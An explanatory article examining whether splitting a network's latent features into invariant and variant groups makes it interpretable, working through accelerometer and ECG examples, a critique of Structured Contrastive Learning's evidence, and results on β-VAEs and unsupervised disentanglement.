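# Splitting a neural network's latent features into invariant and variant groups: what it shows about interpretability

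## Background: latent features, invariance and the claim of interpretability

A neural network computes intermediate numbers, called latent features, as it turns an input into an output. In an ordinary network, nobody decides in advance what any of these numbers stands for. Some training methods split them into an invariant group and a variant group. Training pushes the invariant features to stay the same when the input undergoes a chosen transformation, and it pushes the variant features to change, or at least leaves them free to. Much of the literature calls these groups "content" and "style". Researchers who build such networks often describe them as interpretable, meaning that a person can understand what the network does by looking at its parts. *Structured Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Latent Representations* (Shen, Tu and Shi, 2025), for example, presents its version of the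 split as a way to turn a black box into a "glass box". Inferring from the split that a network is interpretable takes several steps, and each can fail separately.

### A phone in a pocket

Motion data from phones make a convenient example. In *Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers*, Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore (2010) asked 29 volunteers to carry an Android phone in a front trouser pocket while they walked, jogged, went up and down stairs, sat and stood. The phone's accelerometer measured acceleration along three axes 20 times a second, and the researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows, so each window contains 200 readings of three numbers, or 600 numbers in all. The readings peak about every half second when a person walks and about every quarter second when they jog. Gravity adds a steady 9.8 m/s², which falls along the y axis when the person is on their feet.

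Now suppose the phone goes into the pocket upside down. The person walks as before, but gravity appears on the y axis with the opposite sign. Yurtman and Barshan (2017) give the general rule in *Activity Recognition Invariant to Sensor Orientation with Wearable Motion Sensors*. Where the phone would have recorded $v_n$, the turned phone records $Rv_n$, and the rotation matrix $R$ is the same for every reading in the window as long as the phone stays in its new position. Almost all of the 600 numbers change, although the activity has not. When Yurtman and Barshan simulated randomly oriented sensors on five public datasets, activity recognition accuracy fell by about 21% on average.

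Activity and orientation are two *factors of variation*, properties of the world that differ between inputs and help to produce them. The wearer and the looseness of the pocket are others. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, give the example of a photograph, which results from the interaction of light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces. Several factors affect each pixel, just as several affect each accelerometer reading.

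### From readings to features

Kwapisz and colleagues reduced the 600 numbers to 43 summary features, such as the average acceleration on each axis and the time between peaks, and gave those to their classifiers. They designed the features themselves and knew beforehand what each one meant.

An *encoder* replaces that handwork. It is a function $f$, here a neural network, that maps a window $x$ to a vector of features $h = f(x)$, the *latent representation*. Training sets the network's parameters. In *RelCon*, Xu, Narain and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder on a billion short segments of accelerometer data from 87,376 participants in an Apple study. It computes 256 features for each segment. Nobody wrote down what those features mean, and a claim of interpretability is a claim to know at least some of this.

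What an encoder learns depends on its objective, a quantity (the loss) that training makes as small as it can. In an *autoencoder* the encoder works together with a decoder $g$, which maps the features back to an input. Training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\sum_t L\big(x^{(t)},\, g(f(x^{(t)}))\big),$$

where $L$ measures the discrepancy between a training example and its reconstruction. As Bengio and colleagues point out, something has to prevent the encoder and decoder from simply copying the input, and the classical remedy is to allow fewer features than there are input numbers. Suppose the encoder has to squeeze the 600 numbers of a window into 20 features. The decoder must still produce different readings for an upright phone and an upside-down one, so the features have to retain the orientation along with the activity. Nothing in the objective keeps them apart, though, and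 every one of the 20 features may depend on both.

A *contrastive objective* needs no decoder, because it works by comparison. The developer takes one window as the anchor, matches it with a positive, and gathers other windows as negatives. A *positive pair* is two inputs that the developer treats as sharing what matters, usually an input and a transformed copy of it. In the phone example the positive is the anchor window after the computer has applied a random rotation to it. The standard loss, which Xu and colleagues set out for accelerometer data, is

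$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s(a,n)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s(a,p)$ is the similarity between the anchor's features and the positive's, $s(a,n)$ is the same for a negative, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the scale. With a single negative, the loss is about 0.69 when the two similarities are equal and about 0.05 when $s(a,p)$ exceeds $s(a,n)$ by $3\tau$. Training thus makes the features of the two orientations of one window more similar to each other and less similar to those of other windows. Without the negatives, an encoder could make the positive pair match perfectly by giving every window the same features.

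The choice of pairs determines what should stay the same, as *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Wearables* (2024) also notes. But pairs specify this imprecisely. A rotated copy has the same activity as the original, but also the same wearer, pocket and ten seconds, so features that identify the wearer can be just as stable under rotation as features that identify the activity. Yarici, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in motion data in *Subject Invariant Contrastive Learning for Human Activity Recognition*. After standard contrastive training, windows from one person tended to have more similar features than windows in general, and recognition was less accurate for people absent from the training data.

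### Invariance and disentanglement

A feature is *invariant* to orientation if turning the phone leaves it unchanged. One such feature that can be written by hand is the length of a reading, $\lVert v_n \rVert$, because a rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length. The raw reading changes from $v_n$ to $Rv_n$ when the phone turns. It is *equivariant*, which means that it changes in a fixed, predictable way when the input changes. Equivariance is a stronger property than changing with orientation, since a feature that jumped to an arbitrary new value at every turn of the phone would also change but would not be equivariant.

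Making features invariant to rotation can remove information that helps distinguish activities, such as sitting and standing. Neither posture produces a rhythm, and Kwapisz and colleagues could tell them apart mainly because the phone's orientation relative to the Earth changes when the wearer sits down, so gravity falls along a different axis. Using only the length of the acceleration vector, which is close to 9.8 m/s² in both postures, discards this clue, as would an encoder with perfect invariance to rotation. In Yurtman and Barshan's experiments, using only the length left accuracy 13.5% below that of correctly oriented sensors on average. Rotating each window to line up with its own main directions of movement reduced the loss to about 7.6%, but this method also discards the direction of gravity.

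*Disentanglement* means that different parts of the latent representation capture different factors of variation. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from invariance because an invariant feature discards information about a factor, whereas a disentangled representation keeps that information in another part. They favour disentanglement because it is often hard to know in advance which factors will matter, and because the same features may later have to serve several tasks. They therefore advise separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. For example, orientation is noise when counting steps, but it provides most of the evidence about whether the wearer has sat down.

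Splitting a representation into an invariant and a variant group is a way to try to achieve disentanglement through invariance. The invariant group discards the orientation, and the variant group should encode it. A contrastive loss on the invariant group only removes orientation from that group, so some other part of the objective has to make the variant group encode it.

### Two ways to make a split

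More commonly, developers fix the division before training. They assign, say, the first 32 of 128 features to the invariant group and build this split into the network or its objective. The contrastive loss then applies only to those 32 features, and the other 96 get a different loss or none.

Such splits are older than the current contrastive methods. Around 2000, bilinear models, which multiply two sets of variables together, separated content from style in pictures of faces and lettering. Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, made such a split with an ordinary autoencoder. They trained some of its features to predict a label, such as a face's expression, left the rest to help with reconstruction, and penalised covariance between the two sets. The remaining features came to encode the person's identity, and the researchers could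 change a face's expression and keep the person recognisable. Without the penalty, information about the expression spread through the hundreds of remaining features, and changing the expression label no longer altered the picture.

Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, needed to know only which images belonged to the same class. They called their two groups "specified" and "unspecified" and warned that the unspecified group might carry all the information while the decoder learned to ignore the specified group. To prevent this, they swapped the unspecified parts of two images and had a second network check that each result still belonged to its original class.

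The other way is to look for a division in a trained network. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, do this with language models. Without changing the model, they learn a rotation of its internal feature space and cut the rotated space into blocks. The search uses no labels. It minimises the distance between each data point and its nearest neighbour within a block, on the reasoning that cutting through a natural unit would scatter the points, and it merges blocks that share too much information. The researchers then examine which inputs have similar values in a block to work out what the block encodes. For phone data, one could similarly train an ordinary encoder and then search its features for combinations that stay constant when the phone turns. Whoever inspected the resulting groups would name them, whereas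 a fixed division names its groups before training.

### Six premises between the split and interpretability

The inference is that, because developers have split the features into a group that stays the same and a group that changes, a person can understand the network through these groups. This is valid only with six further premises, which are easy to confuse with one another because a network that satisfies one may well satisfy others.

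1. *The objective was met.* Training lowers a loss, but it can stop short of the goal, or reach the goal on the training data and miss it on new data. In that case the "invariant" features of a walking window would still shift when somebody turned the phone over.

2. *Meeting the objective ties the groups to real factors.* A low loss is a fact about pairs of inputs, whereas activity and orientation are properties of the world, and something has to connect them. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the connection holds; Koyama, Miyato and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance-adapted decomposition and Lasso-type contrastive learning*, credit von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) with showing that contrastive learning can separate what is invariant to all the transformations from everything else. A failure would be an invariant group that holds perfectly still under rotation but records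 only how vigorous the movement is, so that walking and climbing stairs come out alike.

3. *Each group holds only its own information.* A group may encode its intended factor and carry traces of another one as well, which researchers call leakage. Somebody who saw nothing but the orientation features could then still work out whether the wearer was walking or jogging.

4. *The network uses the groups as labelled.* The presence of information in a feature does not settle what the later layers do with it, and a classifier that receives all 128 features can draw on any of them. It might, for example, rely on the orientation features to tell sitting from standing, although the developers had set those features aside as irrelevant to the activity.

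5. *The label names what was learned.* The designed role of a group is what its developers say it is for, and its learned content is what it encodes after training, which somebody has to measure. The group with the label "activity" might turn out to sort windows mainly by who was carrying the phone.

6. *A person can read the result.* A group of 32 features with a correct label is still a list of 32 numbers. An engineer who looked up the activity features of a misclassified window might be unable to tell from them what had gone wrong, or to predict what the network would do with the next window.

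## A recent example: Structured Contrastive Learning

Shen and colleagues start from a failure much like the one with the upside-down phone. They shifted an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, by 75 milliseconds. The heartbeat kept its shape, but the cosine similarity between the network's features before and after the shift fell from 1.0 to about 0.2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

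Shen and colleagues blame what they call "laissez-faire" representation learning, in which training on the task alone lets the features take any form that solves the task. Their solution, Structured Contrastive Learning, divides the features into groups before training. Besides the invariant and variant groups, it allows for a third group of free features, which are shaped only by the task.

### The loss

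Each training step compares a window $x$ with a transformed copy $T(x)$ and with a different window $x_{\text{neg}}$. The comparisons use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity and so runs from 0 to 2. Let $I$ be the distance between the invariant features of $x$ and $T(x)$, $V$ the distance between their variant features, and $N$ the distance between the invariant features of $x$ and $x_{\text{neg}}$. The contrastive loss is then

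$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{I}{(1+\beta V)\,N},$$

where the constant $\beta \ge 0$ sets how much the variant group counts. The loss falls when the invariant features of the two copies move together, when their variant features move apart, or when different windows become easier to tell apart in the invariant group. (Shen and colleagues write that the denominator increases when the variant features are too similar. It decreases, which is why the loss goes up.)

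Training minimises the sum of an ordinary task loss and this loss multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. For motion data, the task is to identify the activity, and the classifier receives the features from every group.

### What the formula enforces

The slopes of the loss indicate how hard training pushes on each group:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I} = \frac{1}{(1+\beta V)N}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V} = -\frac{\beta I}{(1+\beta V)^2 N}.$$

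The slope for the variant group contains $I$ as a factor, so it shrinks as the invariant group approaches its target. With $\beta = 1$, $N = 1$ and $V = 0.5$, the numbers are as follows.

| Invariant distance $I$ | Loss | Slope in $I$ | Slope in $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.667 | −0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.667 | −0.004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

As $I$ approaches zero, the pull on the invariant group stays constant per unit of distance, while the push on the variant group falls to zero. (Per unit of angle between the vectors, both weaken, but the push weakens faster.) Once $I$ reaches zero, the loss is zero whether the variant features of the two copies are identical or opposite. The variant group therefore gets most of its push early in training, when the invariant features still change as the phone turns. Later, it is trained almost entirely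 by the task loss, which is for recognising the activity.

A larger variant distance can also offset a larger invariant distance in the loss. With the same constants, $I = 0.1$ and $V = 0$ give a loss of 0.1, and so do $I = 0.3$ and $V = 2$. The invariant group moves three times as far in the second case, so a low contrastive loss doesn't guarantee that this group moves little.

A different problem concerns what the variant features have to encode while the push lasts. The formula pairs a window with its transformed copy, so suppose that the anchor is always in its original orientation. The variant distance has its maximum of 2 when the variant features of the copy point in exactly the opposite direction to those of the anchor. For this to happen under every rotation, all the rotated copies of a window must share one direction. At its maximum, then, the variant term leaves the direction of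 these features with a single piece of information, whether somebody has rotated the window or not. A turn of 40 degrees and a turn of 140 degrees look the same. (The length of the feature vector could still differ, but cosine distance ignores length.)

Variant features that recorded the rotation angle would score worse than a flag for whether the recording was rotated. For rotations about one axis by an angle $\theta$, a natural code is the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which gives $V = 1 - \cos\theta$. With $\beta = 1$ and $N = 1$, the loss averages $0.58\,I$ over all angles, compared with $0.33\,I$ for the flag. The flag is also easy to compute from the recordings of Kwapisz and colleagues, because in every activity except sitting, a network can mostly just check for gravity on the y axis.

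If the developer also rotates the anchor at random, both copies count as rotated and the flag no longer distinguishes them. Shen and colleagues transformed the anchor in their heart-signal experiment, which has no variant group, but they do not specify whether they did so for the motion data. Even with two random rotations, the variant features only have to differ between the copies, whereas equivariant designs also require them to change with the angle in an orderly way.

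The formula also doesn't keep information about the activity out of the variant group. The classifier reads those features, so encoding the activity there can lower the task loss, and no other term penalizes it.

Individual features have no fixed meaning under this loss. *CCAR* (2026), a paper on structured features, proves that if a loss depends only on inner products between feature vectors, rotating the whole feature space leaves it unchanged. Cosine distance depends only on inner products, so any rotation of the 32 invariant features among themselves leaves $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged, and a classifier that begins with a linear layer can undo the rotation. Any meaning that comes from the loss therefore belongs to the group as a whole, and feature 7 could represent something different in the next training run.

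### The heart-signal experiment

Shen and colleagues wanted to retrieve ECGs with similar heartbeats from a database, regardless of when each recording began. They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a range of likely values for each feature instead of a single value. It computes 256 features, and they had trained it on seven-second recordings from three public datasets. They then compared this model with two versions that they trained further, one on shifted recordings and the other with their contrastive loss.

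When recordings were shifted in time, the original network's features had an average similarity of 0.25 to those of the unshifted recordings. The contrastive loss raised this to 0.91. Training on shifted recordings without this loss left the similarity below 0.25, which Shen and colleagues call counterintuitive and attribute to overfitting. A simpler explanation, which they touch on when discussing retrieval, is that an autoencoder's features must retain the timing of the beats, just as they must retain a phone's orientation, so training on more shifted recordings gives them more timings to retain.

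Retrieval also improved. The original network and the one trained on extra shifted data returned recordings whose beats lined up with the query's, at similarities of 0.52 to 0.63. The contrastive version returned recordings with similar waveforms but different timing, at a similarity of 0.94.

This is good evidence that the loss can make features stable, but not evidence about splitting them, because Shen and colleagues designated all 256 features as invariant. With no variant features, $V$ disappears and the loss reduces to $I/N$. A split would have suited this case well, since a variant group could have held the timing that the decoder needs.

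A similarity of 0.91 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the features of two unrelated patients had a similarity of 0.9, then 0.91 between two copies of one recording would mean very little. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, account for this by dividing the average distance the features move under a transformation by the average distance between the features of different inputs. Shen and colleagues do not discuss such a comparison, although the distance $N$ in their loss does discourage features from crowding together in general.

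### The motion experiment

The second experiment does split the features. It uses phone recordings from Kwapisz and colleagues and a small convolutional network with 128 features, 32 of them invariant. For each method, Shen and colleagues report accuracy, which is the share of windows the network classifies correctly, and rotation consistency, which is the share it classifies the same way before and after a rotation.

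The baseline network reached 58.64% accuracy and 64.97% consistency. Adding randomly rotated windows to the training data, without a contrastive loss, raised these to 84.03% and 94.57%. Standard contrastive training raised them to 84.90% and 95.11%, and the full method to 86.65% and 95.38%. The rotated data accounts for about 25 of the 28 points of accuracy that the full method gains over the baseline.

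The "standard" version also has 32 invariant features, but its other 96 are free. Comparing it with the full method therefore tests the variant term, which adds 1.75 points of accuracy and 0.27 points of consistency. Measuring what the split contributes requires varying its size, which Shen and colleagues did in a further test. These are the accuracies (%) under a combined rotation about all three axes.

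| Invariant features (of 128) | Standard: the rest free | Structured: the rest variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.25 | 87.14 |
| 32 | 85.84 | 87.69 |
| 64 | 85.09 | 86.68 |
| 96 | 84.57 | 85.70 |
| 128 | 84.41 | not reported |

With the variant term, the best split scores 0.55 points higher than using no invariant group, and the other two splits score lower than using none. Shen and colleagues call the result for zero invariant features "seemingly paradoxical" and conclude that the variant mechanism organises the features even without a partition. But it is unclear what they trained in that case, because $I$ and $N$ are both distances between invariant features. Without any such features, their formula is undefined, and they don't give another one.

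However they trained it, that network recognised activities with 87.14% accuracy from features that were all nominally variant. Such features can evidently hold plenty of information about the activity. We therefore can't assume that the 96 variant features in the network with the best split lack this information, though this result doesn't prove that they hold it.

Shen and colleagues give no error bars for these numbers and do not mention repeating a training run. The current version of the phone data has 5,424 ten-second windows, according to the WISDM Lab, the Fordham University group that released it. If Shen and colleagues tested on a fifth of them, about 1,085, the gap of 0.55 points would be six windows and the gap of 1.75 points nineteen. The standard error of a single accuracy near 87% would be about one point. Testing both networks on the same windows makes the comparison somewhat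 more precise than this suggests, but accuracy also varies between training runs, and *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that this variation can reorder rankings based on single runs. The network with 32 invariant features scores 86.65% in the main comparison and 87.69% in the test of split sizes, which hints at the size of this variation, though the rotations may have differed.

Differences between people are larger still. In *Rotation-Invariant Multi-IMU Activity Recognition under Independent Per-Location Orientation Shifts*, Baek, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested networks on people absent from the training data. For one conventional network on two datasets with eight people each, the standard deviation across people was about 6 to 8 points. A half-point lead in what may be one run therefore does not show that the split improved anything. The evidence that the variant term helped is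 stronger, because the version with it scored higher at every split size where Shen and colleagues tried both versions.

### The case for the method

Structured Contrastive Learning had its best results when Shen and colleagues added random noise to the windows, a test that had little to do with rotation. With slight noise, the baseline was about 88.5% accurate and the network trained on rotated data only 85.6%, so ordinary augmentation seems to have reduced accuracy on upright phones. The structured network with 32 invariant features reached 90.2%. Under the heaviest noise, its accuracy was still 88.0%, against 84.2% with augmentation and 82.5% for the standard contrastive version. It had no advantage under extreme rotation, where it tied with augmentation at 84.4% and the network with no invariant features did best, at 86.7%.

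Shen and colleagues also argue that splitting the features lets developers choose how much of the representation to constrain. Forcing every feature to be invariant can suppress information that the task needs. The method can act on any intermediate layer and needs no change to the network's architecture. Results from Kvinge and colleagues lend some support to the general approach. They found that self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, were more invariant than supervised ones only when their training combined a contrastive loss with the relevant transformations.

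Shen and colleagues infer from this control that the network is interpretable. They write that practitioners can monitor the feature groups and diagnose failures. Part of this is plausible, because an engineer who knows which 32 features should stay stable can rotate a new window, measure how far they move, and treat a large movement as a warning. This check isn't possible in an ordinary network, because nobody has specified which of its features should be stable. But the check relies only on the training goal and would work just as well if nobody knew what the 32 features encoded. Shen and colleagues do not describe a failure they diagnosed this way.

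### What accuracy, consistency and t-SNE plots measure

Accuracy measures the whole network, so it can be high whether the information about the activity is in the invariant group, the variant group or both. It can also hide the loss of a particular distinction. Sitting and standing make up only 5.7% and 4.6% of the WISDM windows, so a network that answered "sitting" for both would lose less than five percentage points of accuracy. Invariance to rotation puts this distinction at risk. *Gravity-Aware Hierarchical Routing for Lightweight SensorLLM on Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a model in which one component decides which windows need special treatment as static postures. When that component received only the spread of the readings on each axis, without the averages that reflect the direction of gravity, the model's score fell by 8 points on a measure that weights all activities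 equally. Shen and colleagues treat rotation as a change that preserves meaning, and they don't report accuracies for individual activities, which would show whether their network still separates sitting from standing.

Rotation consistency also measures only the network's answers, and Kvinge and colleagues prove that a network's output can be invariant when its features are not. Suppose two features have the values 3 and 0, and turning the phone changes them to 8 and 5. A classifier that uses only their difference gets 3 both times and gives the same answer, although both features changed. A network that labeled every window "walking" would have 100% consistency and, on this dataset, 38.4% accuracy. Kvinge and colleagues also found that networks with random weights could be more invariant than ones that had learned invariance or had it built in.

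The visual evidence for the "glass box" is a set of t-SNE plots, which draw each feature vector as a dot on a plane and keep near neighbours close together as far as possible. In Shen and colleagues' plots, the baseline's dots are scattered, while the structured network's dots form a separate cluster for each activity. One can infer little from such a picture, because even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding the same constant to all the squared distances between points leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose points in the same cluster are at a squared distance of 1 and points in different clusters at 4. The distances are then 1 and 2, and the clusters are distinct. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.20, which are nearly equal,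 yet t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture.

Earlier theorems guarantee that well-separated clusters appear separated in the plots, so the plots may well be faithful here. If so, they show that the features distinguish activities, which the accuracy already implies. Clusters of activities don't show whether orientation is missing from one group of features and present in the other.

Set against the six premises, the evidence looks like this.

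| Premise | What Shen and colleagues report | What is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The objective was met | Feature similarity for heart signals; for motion data, only the consistency of the answers | How far each group of the motion network moves under rotation, relative to the distance between different windows |
| The groups match real factors | Accuracy, for all the features together | Tests of each group against the activity, the rotation and the wearer |
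| Each group holds only its own information | Nothing direct; the network with only variant features recognises activities well | Attempts to predict the rotation from the invariant group and the activity from the variant group, using probes |
| The network uses the groups as labelled | Nothing | Interventions that swap or delete one group and record the change in the answers |
| The label names what was learned | t-SNE plots of activity clusters | An examination of which windows each group treats as alike |
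| A person can read the result | The statement that practitioners can monitor and diagnose | A test with people |

Most of the missing measurements would have been easy to make. The experimenter knows each rotation exactly because the computer applies it, and the phone dataset records both the activity and the wearer's ID number.

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, report measurements of this kind for another method that learns an invariant and a variant group. They trained on an artificial system with known factors, using five random seeds, and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true factors that the features predict. When they divided the features using correct positive pairs, the invariant group had an $R^2$ of 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.001. They then shuffled the pairs, so that the partners no longer shared their invariant factors, and divided the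 features of the same trained encoder again. The $R^2$ of the invariant group fell to 0.71, while that of all the features together stayed at 0.998, because a score for the whole representation cannot detect information that is in the wrong group.

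## What unsupervised disentanglement research found

Most of the methods described so far use information beyond the raw data, such as class labels or transformations the developer has chosen. Between about 2017 and 2021, many researchers instead trained networks on unlabelled inputs alone and hoped that each feature would come to encode one factor of variation. Their results bear mainly on the second premise, that meeting the objective ties the features to real factors, because here the objective has to do this without any outside information.

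### How a β-VAE works

The best-known method comes from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of network that Shen and colleagues used for heart signals. For each input $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for every feature. The network then draws the feature's value $z_j$ at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the drawn values. Training maximises

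$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction. It is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the actual input, averaged over the random draws. The second term is a penalty on the difference between the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ and a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, in which every feature is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For normal distributions the penalty, before multiplication by $\beta$, is

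$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

A feature with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it is pure noise. A feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.3. The penalty therefore grows as the network keeps more information about the input, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted. At $\beta = 1$ the method is an ordinary VAE.

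Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a larger penalty on the information held in the features would separate the factors. If independent factors generated the data, the most efficient code under a prior with independent features should give each factor its own feature. In their experiments with photographs of faces, a β-VAE had separate features for head angle, emotion and hair style, while an ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. However, the β-VAE reconstructs images less accurately, because its features can hold less information and so lose fine detail, as *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) also notes.

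Higgins and colleagues partly acknowledged a gap in this reasoning. They pointed out that independent features need not be disentangled, since older statistical methods can find independent features that don't line up with the factors.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this gap into a theorem. The idea is easiest to see with two factors. Let $z_1$ be how vigorously a person moves and $z_2$ how far their phone is tilted, and suppose that these are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

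$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each new variable has variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$. A decoder that rotates them back and then proceeds as before will generate the same distribution of recordings.

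But the new variables are entangled. If the person moves more vigorously, so that $z_1$ rises from 0 to 1 while the tilt stays at 0, then $u_1$ rises to 0.71 and $u_2$ falls to −0.71. More data wouldn't help choose between the two descriptions, because they predict the same data.

By the theorem, any set of two or more independent continuous factors has infinitely many invertible re-encodings that leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. The proof converts any factors that aren't normally distributed into normal variables, rotates the full set, and then reverses the conversion. Hence a method that uses only the inputs may find features that are perfectly disentangled under one description of the data but entangled under another that fits equally well.

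Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement depends on *inductive biases*, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and on data whose real factors match those preferences. They don't claim that it can never work in practice.

The theorem concerns single features, but the example also applies to groups. Rotating the invariant features among themselves preserves the split between the groups. A rotation that mixes them with variant features changes the split, and this change can't be detected from the distribution of the inputs alone. Positive pairs can supply some of the missing information.

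### How to score disentanglement

Testing what happens in practice requires a way to measure separation. When Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed theirs, researchers still mostly judged by looking at pictures. Their framework has three measures, known together as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Locatello and colleagues describe how to compute them. For each known factor, one trains a model to predict the factor from the features and records how much the prediction relies on each feature. Suppose the result for two factors and two features is this importance matrix:

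| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 0 |
| Orientation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Disentanglement* measures whether each feature is important for only one factor, so it uses the columns. Dividing the first column by its sum gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread, is 0.918 bits, so feature 1's score is $1 - 0.918 = 0.082$. Feature 2 is important only for orientation, so its score is 1. Feature 1 accounts for three quarters of the total importance and feature 2 for one quarter, so the overall score is $0.75 \times 0.082 + 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.31$.

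*Completeness* measures whether each factor depends on a single feature, so it uses the rows. Activity depends on one feature and scores 1, while orientation depends equally on two and scores 0, for an average of 0.5. *Informativeness* is the prediction error, which the matrix doesn't show. It has to be reported separately because features can be well separated and still predict the factors badly.

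Completeness needs an adjustment when features are split into groups. Suppose two invariant features encode the activity equally and two variant features encode the orientation equally. Completeness is then only 0.5 (with entropy scaled to equal 1 for an even spread over all four features), although the groups are perfectly separate. Summing the importances within each group before computing the score raises it to 1.

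All of this requires knowing the factors and their values for many inputs. For phone data, the activity and a simulated rotation would qualify, but nobody recorded how loose the volunteers' pockets were. A feature that encodes looseness would not raise the score, and the score would not detect whether the activity features also encoded looseness.

### An experiment with 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, including the β-VAE, at six strengths of regularisation (for the β-VAE, six values of $\beta$). They trained each combination with 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten features. The factors used to generate the images were known, so the researchers could compute six disentanglement scores, including one from DCI.

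The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Runs with a bad setting often scored higher than runs with a good one because of a lucky seed. Good-looking features from a single β-VAE run are therefore weak evidence that the method separates factors reliably.

This would matter less if developers could recognise the good runs. They can compute a score if they have labels, but the methods were meant to work without them. Measures that don't require labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the scores. Developers could also find good settings on a labelled dataset and reuse them elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues compared this strategy with picking a model at random. A useless strategy would do at least as well as the random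 pick about half the time.

| Where the chosen settings were reused | Trials in which they did at least as well as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

Even the settings in the first row come with no way to tell good seeds from bad. The drop in the second row also indicates that the scores measure somewhat different things. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that what counts as disentangled sometimes depends on the score used.

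Several of the methods try to make the features independent. With stronger regularisation, the randomly drawn feature values became less correlated, but the means $\mu_j$, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally became *more* correlated. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly. So the first premise, that training met its objective, can be true of the drawn values but false of the means that people later inspect.

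Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that models with higher disentanglement scores let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They caution against reading much into this because the models they tested did not reliably disentangle the factors. They did not test interpretability, which they list among the benefits that future work should demonstrate.

### Why separation sometimes appears anyway

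A β-VAE sometimes lines up its features with the factors, which should almost never happen if rotated features are just as good, as the theorem implies. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the usual implementation of the encoder, in which the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others. Developers probably adopted this restriction because it simplifies the computation, but it also makes the objective depend on rotation.

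Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns two features, $x$ and $y$, into three outputs: $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. Noise in the features causes an average squared error of

$$50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2,$$

where $50 = 4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2$. The penalty term in effect limits how small the product of the two variances can be. Say that this product is 0.0001. The network does best by encoding $x$ precisely and letting $y$ be noisy, which brings the error down to 0.245. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coefficients are 30.5 and 22.5. The two features now matter almost equally, so the network can't save much by making one of them noisy, and the lowest possible error is 0.524.

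Training therefore favours features that differ as much as possible in their effect on the output. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A β-VAE separates two factors if they happen to lie along such directions, for instance because one changes the image much more than the other. If two factors have equally large effects in perpendicular directions, every rotation of them gives the same loss, so training favours none of them.

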